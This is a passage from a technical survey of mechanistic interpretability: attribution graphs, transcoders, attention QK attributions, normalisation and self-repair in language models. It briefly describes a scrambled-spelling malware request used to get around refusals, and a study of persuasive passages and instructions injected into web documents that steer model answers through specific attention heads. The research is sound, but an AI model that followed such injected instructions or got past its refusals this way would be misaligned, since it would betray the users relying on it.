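An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace a path back past it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back to the words that activated them. They think the CLT did badly because the prompt was unlike ordinary text, as are many other attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

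Because error nodes are constants, they can also hide nonlinear effects. In the original model, changing an early feature can change the part of a later MLP's output that the transcoders miss, but in the local replacement model that part stays fixed. If two features have a joint effect that the transcoders failed to learn, the graph includes that effect in an error node with no connection to either feature.

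Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. One of the scores, completeness, measures this one step at a time. They calculate the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. For the target feature in the example, the share is 1.6 out of 1.9, or 84%.

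Replacement measures influence along complete paths to the output. It is the share of that influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, completeness is 0.80 regardless of path length, but replacement is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if every path has two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ if every path has four.

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
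|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer (CLT) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The table's scores are for the 18-layer research model, with 10 million features for each type of transcoder. Completeness is almost the same for both types, so they explain about the same share of a typical step. Per-layer transcoders have a much lower replacement score, probably mainly because their paths are longer. Even with the CLT, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

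Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but it lowers the scores further because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default settings), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Both scores come from the frozen edges, so they don't measure linearity. A graph could score 1 on both and still be wrong about what happens when a feature changes.

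A higher replacement score doesn't always mean that the transcoders reproduce the model's predictions better. The joint review describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. This reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly reduced the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. The review also reports that many graphs contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

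### Features that are off

A feature can affect an answer by being off, but standard attribution graphs show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the prompt contains a familiar name or a question the model can answer. To explain why the model made up a particular answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off.

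Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0. It receives 1.5 because the prompt is a question and −1.2 because a name looks familiar. Its pre-activation is 0.3, so it is off. Without the familiar name, the pre-activation would be 1.5 and the feature would be on, so the −1.2 input may have determined whether the model answered. The graph doesn't show this input because it leaves out inactive features and their incoming edges.

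Interactions with inactive features are still linear before the threshold, since researchers can calculate the edges into an inactive feature in the same way as for an active one. The difficulty is that there are tens of millions of inactive features, and most are irrelevant to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a well-known person such as Michael Jordan and the other about an invented one, Michael Batkin. They then looked only at features that either prompt in a pair had activated. This works well when researchers already suspect which difference matters, but it loses an advantage of attribution graphs, which don't usually require a hypothesis in advance.

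The paper also suggests looking for inactive features that would switch on if researchers removed a single active one. Li's method makes a similar prediction for SAEs, because it calculates a new score for every feature. In the joint review, Nanda and Lindsey list finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

### Open tools and other kinds of models

The most widely used open implementation is probably circuit-tracer, a library that builds and prunes graphs and lets researchers test them by changing features. When Hanna and colleagues described it in 2025, it worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI comes from a modified copy of the library, and its page now lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B.

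Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, also lets people make graphs without writing code. Users had generated over 7,000 by the time of the joint review. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added graphs that also trace attention.

Circuit-tracer requires already-trained transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library that trains CLTs and then builds the graphs with circuit-tracer. They trained a CLT for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores for the 18-layer model, but the models and transcoders differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the method has improved.

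Researchers now use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they then test. Hanna and Ameisen used them to look for planning in Qwen 3 models, for example by finding features for a rhyme before the model wrote the rhyming word. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, changing these features to favor a different rhyme made the model use that rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly large effect, since the models rhymed only about 60% of the time without changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs of Gemma 2 2B before and after researchers edit a fact stored in the model.

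Long conversations are harder to graph because the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over each turn of a conversation and train SAEs on the averages. Their graphs for Qwen 2.5 7B have one set of features per turn and layer instead of one per token and layer. The averages keep the general topic and style of a turn but lose most of the detail about individual words, so these graphs are suited to broader questions.

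*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images. The model processes image and text in separate streams, so the researchers trained transcoders for each. At three depths in both streams, the transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs on the tradeoff between accuracy and the number of active features.

Yang and colleagues built graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which takes images and text. An image encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the text tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs. The graphs can therefore connect parts of an image to words in the answer, but they don't explain the computation inside the image encoder.

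They also tested the graphs by changing features, but in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The results are therefore evidence about how that version works, and the original model could respond differently to the same changes.

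## Attention and the choice of where to look

Attribution graphs fix every attention weight at its value on one prompt, so they can show what a head copied from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. On some prompts, finding the right token is most of what the model has to do.

### One attention head

An attention head updates the vector at position $i$ using the vectors at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. Leaving out normalisation, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe a head in terms equivalent to

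$$s_{ij} = r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the residual-stream vector at position $i$, $s_{ij}$ the score and $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight. Position $i$ is the query and position $j$ is the key. The matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are fixed weights. The middle formula is the softmax.

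Copying is linear given the attention weights, as in the edges of an attribution graph. A feature at position $j$ with direction $d$ contributes its activation times $\alpha_{ij} W_{OV}\, d$ to position $i$.

The score is a different kind of function, because the residual stream enters it twice. If the query vector is a sum of features with activations $a_m$ and directions $d_m$, and the key vector is a sum of features with activations $b_n$ and directions $d_n$, then

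$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n\, (d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n)$$

Each term in the score comes from a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, so a query feature can contribute only in combination with features at the key. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Doubling both activations raises the pair's contribution to 12. As in a gated MLP, a test that varies one feature at a time would miss this joint effect.

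The number in brackets is fixed only in the simplest models. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key vector according to its token's position, so the number also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

### How positions compete

If a head can attend to two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an earlier feature raises the second score by 2, both weights become 0.50.

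The slope of the second weight with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or $0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.105$. A linear estimate using this slope predicts that raising the score by 2 increases the weight by 0.21, to 0.33. An attribution graph with frozen attention predicts no change in the weight. The table shows the effect on the head's output if the second token supplies 10 units of some feature and the first supplies none.

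| | Weight on second token | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| After the change | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Predicted from the slope | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Predicted with frozen attention | 0.12 | 1.2 |

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses an exact rule for such changes, which multiplies each old weight by $e^{\Delta s}$, where $\Delta s$ is the change in its score, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the example, $0.12 \times e^2$ is about 0.88, which matches the first token's weight before rescaling. Under this rule, raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so a feature gains attention for its token only if it raises that token's score more than the other scores rise.

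A feature's effect therefore depends on unrelated tokens. If the prompt contains a third token with a score of 5, that token receives 95% of the attention. Raising the second score from 0 to 2 then increases its weight from 0.006 to only 0.045.

Slopes are least reliable for tokens that receive almost no attention. A token with a weight of 0.001 has a slope of about 0.001, so an analyst who ranked effects by slope would discard it. But if its score rises by 10, its weight rises to 0.96, while extrapolating from the slope gives 0.011.

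A feature can change both the attention score and the copied content. Suppose the feature in the table raises the second score by 2 and also raises what the second token supplies from 10 units to 15. The change in content alone adds 0.6 to the output, which is the only part that a graph with frozen attention includes. The change in attention alone adds 3.8. Together the two changes add 6.3, so 1.9 of the total comes from the interaction between them.

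### Prompts where freezing removes the explanation

Ameisen and colleagues chose mostly case studies in which attention wasn't central, and they report many prompts where frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless". One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges to the output from "Sally" features on the first mention of the name, so an analyst learns only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

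The missing part is induction, the continuation of a sequence that occurred earlier. In small attention-only models, an early head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector at "Sally" contains the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to "Sally" because its vector contains that information, and copies "Sally" as the next token. Both heads depend on the QK circuit to select the right position. Researchers worked out this mechanism in two-layer models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the newer graphs might count as a regression on this prompt.

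Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph leads from features on the letter "B" to the answer "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features that were active on correct answers, and changing them showed that they were important. They guessed that these features attract the attention of later heads, which then copy the letter. A graph with frozen attention has no edge for that kind of influence.

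Less obvious gaps appear in graphs that otherwise look complete. When the model completed the acronym for an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, the graph showed the word "National" having almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influenced attention patterns.

### Tracing the scores

A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing part to the graphs. Its QK attributions are the terms of the double sum above, with activations taken from SAEs. Each vector is a sum of SAE features, a constant and a reconstruction error, so the attributions also include pairs involving the constant or the error. All the terms for one head and one pair of positions add up exactly to the score. This is true by construction, as it is for the edges of an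 attribution graph.

Earlier work had tried the same decomposition on a smaller scale. For instance, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) interpreted the QK attention involved in circuits of transcoder features. The decomposition is difficult because the number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features at each position, one attention score is a sum of 10,000 feature pairs, and a model has a separate score for every head and every pair of positions.

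To decide which scores matter, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings. The part of an edge between source feature $s$ and target feature $t$ that passes through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s)\; \alpha_h(p_t, p_s)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, and $\alpha_h(p_t, p_s)$ is the weight that head $h$ at the target's position gives to the source's position. Each term in the sum is one head's loading. If one head accounts for most of an edge, an analyst can look up that head's largest QK attributions to see why it attended there.

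On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads with high loadings responded to "Sally" both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to the QK circuits of selected heads, which left the content available for copying unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the earlier step, which moves information about "Aunt" to the next token, the attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at the query and "title preceding a name" features at the key.

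They also examined a prompt that asked in French for the opposite of "petit", which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with "grand". In the graph for this prompt, features for "small" led to features for "large" through a limited set of heads. These heads' attention scores depended partly on "opposite" features at the query. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to give "petit" itself and French synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features at the key had a similar but smaller effect.

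For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported the earlier guess. The heads that retrieved the answer responded to "correct answer" features at the key. Part of this response came from the constant term at the query, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers in any text, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and adding them to the tokens of A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

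The clearest example of what freezing attention hides is a question about whether a banana is yellow. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red", the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The features on "banana" that led to the two answers were similar in kind, but different heads carried the edges. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and wrote features for plausible properties, while another attended to it when the colour didn't match and wrote features for discordant statements. The QK circuits made the comparison: the pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's.

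Changing the query-side features from "yellow" to "red" was enough to move attention from one group to the other and change the answer to "No". The same heads helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Surprisingly, the researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first computed the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates from the weights, without any prompt, how strongly each SAE feature can act as a query or a key in the next layer. For each head, it adds up the ten largest scores that the feature produces with other features. These are scores before the softmax, so a large total indicates that the feature could influence attention, not that it does so on a given text.

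### What the attributions leave out

QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but the head's output depends on its attention weights. In the two-token example, a complete list of the feature pairs behind the second token's score wouldn't explain why its weight is 0.12, because that weight also depends on the first token's score of 2. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the attributions at every position, including the negative ones, but an analyst has to search by hand for which of them kept attention away from a competing token.

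The effect of position on these heads is another gap, which the researchers left for later work. If a text names two aunts, for example, the model should normally repeat the more recent name. In models with rotary encoding, part of the attention score comes from the distance between the tokens, and no feature represents it.

When an experiment changes some attention heads, others can compensate. To remove induction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to change the features in about 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so some later heads had been compensating. Reconstruction errors also hide some paths. The researchers could see that the "correct answer" features came partly from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid how the information had moved between tokens.

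With transcoders, features in distant layers can affect each other through any chain of attention heads in between, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. In a model with 16 heads per layer, there are 17 routes through each layer (a head or the residual stream), so there are about 1.4 million through five layers, not counting the different tokens a chain can pass through. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row.

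But unlike transcoders, these SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so an edge between adjacent layers now includes an effect through the original MLP. The researchers acknowledge that these attributions are no longer linear and may be uninterpretable or highly specific to one prompt. They tried two alternatives that kept the transcoders, but errors accumulated in the residual stream and error nodes dominated the results.

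### How much of an effect runs through attention patterns

Freezing attention weights would matter little if features mostly affected each other through copied content. No published study seems to have measured what share of a typical feature's total effect comes from changes in attention weights. The closest measurements cover selected heads on particular tasks.

The most detailed experiments are by Sun and colleagues, who studied why a language model abandons a correct answer after reading a persuasive passage. They used four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a passage that argued for a wrong answer, then answered a factual question with four options. In another, it chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to prefer it.

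The researchers first looked for attention heads whose output on the persuasive prompt changed the model's answer. They replaced each head's output with its output on a neutral prompt and measured how far the probability of the original answer recovered. Only one or two heads in the middle layers of each model had a large effect. They then left the content these heads copied unchanged and restored only their attention patterns. The table gives the average recovery in percentage points.

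| Head | Factual questions: whole output | Factual questions: pattern only | Web documents: whole output | Web documents: pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47 | 42 | 32 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 | 57 | 27 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen 3 4B, first head | 28 | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 4B, second head | 36 | 28 | 10 | 10 |

Restoring the pattern alone achieved 71–89% of the full recovery on factual questions and 83–102% on web documents. A figure above 100% is possible because the effects of pattern and content needn't add up, so these percentages aren't strict shares. Effects of different heads don't add up either. Restoring the whole output of both Qwen heads together raised the probability by 80 points on factual questions, compared with 64 for the sum of their separate effects, and by 48 on web documents, compared with 24. (Some of this may come from the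 final conversion of the model's output into probabilities, which is also nonlinear.)

These heads copied the option they attended to. Their outputs formed four clusters, one for each option, and successful persuasion moved the output from one cluster to another instead of gradually weakening the original answer. A softmax produces this kind of switch when one score overtakes another by a wide margin.

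Sun and colleagues also found a single direction in the vectors of the option tokens that largely determined which option these heads attended to. Adding it to the keys of one option, at eight times its normal standard deviation, made the models select that option in 56–90% of factual questions, compared with 25% by chance. When they made the corresponding change to the copied content without changing attention, the rate stayed at 25%. A graph with frozen attention would therefore assign this feature almost no effect through these heads, even though it can determine the answer.

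A further experiment froze attention patterns, as attribution graphs do by design. The researchers changed the output of earlier layers at the option tokens, which changed the model's answer. Freezing the attention patterns of the selected heads during this change removed most of the effect on the answer. Copying only the changed patterns into an unmodified run reproduced much of the effect.

These figures are probably near the top of the range, because the researchers picked the heads with the largest effects, kept only examples in which persuasion had changed the answer, and used a format in which the model has to point to one of four options. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) often reports the opposite pattern. For the heads it lists under four arrangements of a prompt, it compares changing only a head's attention pattern with changing only what the head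 writes. In three of the arrangements, changing what the head writes reproduced the original effect better, scoring 0.88 against 0.35 in one case. In the fourth, both changes had substantial effects.

Experiments that change a single direction can also create attention effects that wouldn't occur naturally. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves this for interventions that replace a vector's component along one learned direction with its value from another prompt. For example, suppose a token's score equals the first coordinate of its vector, and two prompts differ only in the second coordinate, which is 2 higher in the other prompt. Swapping in the whole vector from that prompt doesn't change the score. But swapping only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates raises both by 1, so the score rises by 1. In the two-token example, this would raise the second token's weight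 from 0.12 to 0.27. Someone measuring how much of a feature's effect runs through attention would have to rule out such artefacts, for instance by comparing the result with a swap of the whole vector.

### Replacing the attention layer

Transcoders replace MLPs with something easier to analyse, and researchers have tried to build similar replacements for attention. One reason is that models may use attention superposition, where one attention operation is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several operations. If so, the QK attributions of a single head mix unrelated computations.

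*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, describes several attempts to break an attention layer into interpretable parts. The most ambitious was a wide layer with many simple heads, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. It yielded some interpretable heads, but the researchers couldn't get it to train well. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves information between tokens using a fixed weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which is evidence for attention superposition.

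Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matching pairs of query and key features, each a single direction, whose products add up to the attention scores. About a thousand pairs, all related to induction, accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and adding more barely helped. The researchers suspect that single directions are the wrong units for explaining attention patterns. They say their biggest remaining question is why models attend where they do.

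Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is a more complete replacement. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of heads, only a few of which contribute at any token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained about 32,000 heads per layer in place of the original 32, with 128 active per token. Each new head reads one direction at the key position and writes one direction at the query position. Its activation at position $i$ is

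$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (w_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight, $w_v$ the direction it reads and $x_j$ the vector at position $j$. The activation is thus a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, and it is linear in their content for given weights.

The learned heads often had specific functions. One continued repeated sequences only when the next word was "you", an operation that Pythia-160M had split almost equally between two of its original heads. In Llama, on the prompt "36+62=", three heads retrieved partial information about the first number. One indicated that it was between 27 and 43, another that its last digit was 4, 5 or 6, and the third that its last digit was 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. About a quarter of the learned heads were spread over several original heads. On an automatic test, the learned heads were about as interpretable as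 SAE features, with 15 ties in 24 comparisons.

Lorsa simplifies copying much more than it simplifies the choice of where to attend. He et al. wanted one-dimensional QK circuits as well, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the QK dimension, so they kept its original size and made groups of 64 or 128 new heads share the same QK weights. The attention scores are still sums over many pairs of features, and they still pass through a softmax. Most of the trained heads were inactive, and the researchers failed in early attempts to find heads that combine across layers, as the two steps of induction do.

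The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models, which use sparse substitutes for both attention and the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets people build graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention appears as separate nodes between the transcoder features. For each attention node, the site lists the query features and key features that contributed most to its score, alone and in pairs. This approach avoids the problem with the residual-stream SAEs because transcoders still replace the MLPs, but both sets of substitutes add errors to the graph.

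*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the weights instead of the activations. It splits each attention matrix into small components and looks for interactions between them. The components that determine what a layer copies weren't confined to particular heads, which again suggests that heads are not the natural units. The paper says its analysis of attention has "barely scratched the surface", even for a small model.

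### Training a model to attend to less

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model so that it had fewer attention connections to describe, rather than looking for a better description of its existing attention patterns. They added an on-off gate to every connection between a query and a key. The product of the query and key vectors determines the probability that the gate is open, and the head copies nothing through a closed gate. They then trained the model further to reduce the expected number of open gates while keeping its loss close to a target.

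In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections remained, less than one per token for an average head, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. These increases in loss are equivalent to increases in perplexity of roughly 2% and 4%. On a task that involves copying a letter from earlier in a sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the behaviour in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 in the original.

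The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which parts of attention carried the edges in ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Calculating this for one graph also took several minutes in the sparse model instead of several hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

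Their main example, which resembles the French one, is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Both models' graphs link "large" features to the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of this link in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of those five heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries mostly on features for words in quotation marks or brackets. This circuit is consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found in a much larger model, and an analyst can read it without choosing among dozens of heads.

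Sparse attention makes the QK computation smaller but not linear. The scores are still products of queries and keys, the softmax still makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores, and a small change in score can now also turn a gate on or off. The circuits come from the retrained model, which Draye and colleagues show predicts text about as well as the original. But two models with similar losses can use different mechanisms, so a sparse circuit is only a hypothesis about the original model. The feature-level results are also limited to GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would have taken too much computation.

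## Normalisation, compensation and errors that grow with depth

Attribution graphs also freeze the denominators in normalisation, which causes errors when the length of the residual stream changes. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two components at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4. Its total length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so normalisation scales the first component to $3/5 = 0.6$. If researchers remove the second component, the total length falls to 3 and the first component is scaled to 1.0, even though it was 3 before normalisation in both cases. A calculation with a frozen denominator still divides by 5 and predicts 0.6.

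Large additions cause the opposite error. If researchers add a third component of length 12, again at right angles, the total length rises to 13. The next layer reads the new component as $12/13 \approx 0.92$, and the first one shrinks from 0.6 to 0.23. A frozen denominator gives 2.4 for the new component and leaves the first at 0.6. Freezing therefore overstates the effect of the large component and misses how much it shrinks the others.

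Division is the only nonlinear step in normalisation. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed weights. Researchers can merge everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the neighbouring matrices. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, leaves out $\mu$ but still divides.

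### Models without normalisation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the division from four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned in between. On filtered text, the final loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm.

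On unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, but its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. The average rose so much because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

The researchers used the modified models to check direct logit attribution, a common estimate of how much a component adds directly to a token's logit (its score before the final softmax). The estimate holds LayerNorm's denominator fixed. To measure the true direct effect, they subtracted the component from the final residual stream, normalised again, and compared the logits. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be when the denominator is constant.

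Some of that 49% may be harmless, since shifting every token's logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. But the test covers only the last normalisation step, while an edge in an attribution graph can pass through several attention layers, each with its own normalisation step.

In a graph with frozen denominators, neurons that act mainly by changing the denominator would also appear to do almost nothing. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP write large vectors that change all logits by about the same amount, so their direct effect on the probabilities is small. However, they increase the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This brings the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. Removing the three main confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, one at a time, raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version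 without LayerNorm.

### Compensation for a removed component

When researchers remove a component, the model's output often changes less than the component's direct effect would suggest, because the outputs of later components change too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

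Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect on it. For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly. After the replacement it adds about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

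Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final denominators before and after the change, and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

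Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the denominator offsets more than half of the head's effect because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's contribution.

Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream because the output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. On the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects, compensation from normalisation averaged about 30% of the direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

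Another source is erasure. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This can be linear. If the neuron always cancels 70% of what the head writes, a linear description that includes both paths predicts the result exactly, while one that includes only the direct path predicts a fall of $x$.

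The neurons that compensate vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. A fixed linear map would therefore describe erasure poorly across prompts, even if a different linear map could describe it on each one.

Backup components are harder for linear tools to capture because they are inactive until another component is removed. Suppose a head contributes $a$ and a backup contributes $\text{ReLU}(1 - a)$. When $a = 1$, the backup contributes nothing, so a graph of active features leaves it out. Removing the head sets $a$ to 0, so the backup contributes 1 and the total stays the same. Earlier research found heads like this in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. When researchers removed the heads that normally copied the name, the backup heads copied it instead.

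Rushing and Nanda speculate that self-repair happens because each layer improves a running guess at the next token. Several heads could then do the same job, and the output of the first one to do it would also mark the job as done. Not every component seems to have a backup. Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for induction heads, though they didn't test this systematically.

Some self-repair may also be a side effect of the experiment. An ablation can produce internal vectors that no text would produce, and models aren't trained to handle these. Setting a head's output to zero changes the length of the stream the most, and for some heads it even raised the correct token's logit. The researchers recommend replacing outputs with realistic values or freezing normalisation during the test. Freezing normalisation makes the result easier to interpret but excludes a real effect of the component.

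### Small changes with little effect and larger ones with a sudden effect

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes another departure from linearity, in which the output barely responds to a change until the change reaches a certain size. The experiment moved gradually from one prompt's residual-stream vector after the first layer to another's. A linear model's output would change steadily along the way, but the output of trained transformers stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly at a boundary, and then stayed nearly constant again. Models with random weights showed no such stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

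Hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along the path between two prompts, but the path usually crossed only one boundary. So an output can stay nearly flat while many neurons switch on or off, and the number of switches is a poor measure of how nonlinear the overall effect is.

Researchers also call these flat regions activation plateaus. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a plateau's size depends on the direction of the change, using six models including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rotated the vector after an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which this movement crossed a threshold.

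To find candidate feature directions, they averaged the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then combined pairs of directions and modelled the response to a change $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where $f_i$ are the directions, $w_i$ their sensitivities and $F$ some function. If $p = 2$ and two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture leaves the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be larger.

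The fitted $p$ was about 2.3 for the candidate features and about 2 for random directions. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma 2 9B it was 2.4, so an equal mixture has to be about 6% larger than a single direction of the same sensitivity. The difference is small, but the result held in all six models. SAE directions, tested only in Gemma 2 9B, also had a $p$ above 2, though a lower one.

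These results fit a theory about superposition. If a model computes with more features than it has dimensions, it has to suppress the interference between them, so it should respond less to changes that don't match any one feature. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows the model's true features, but the expected pattern did appear in a toy model whose features were known.

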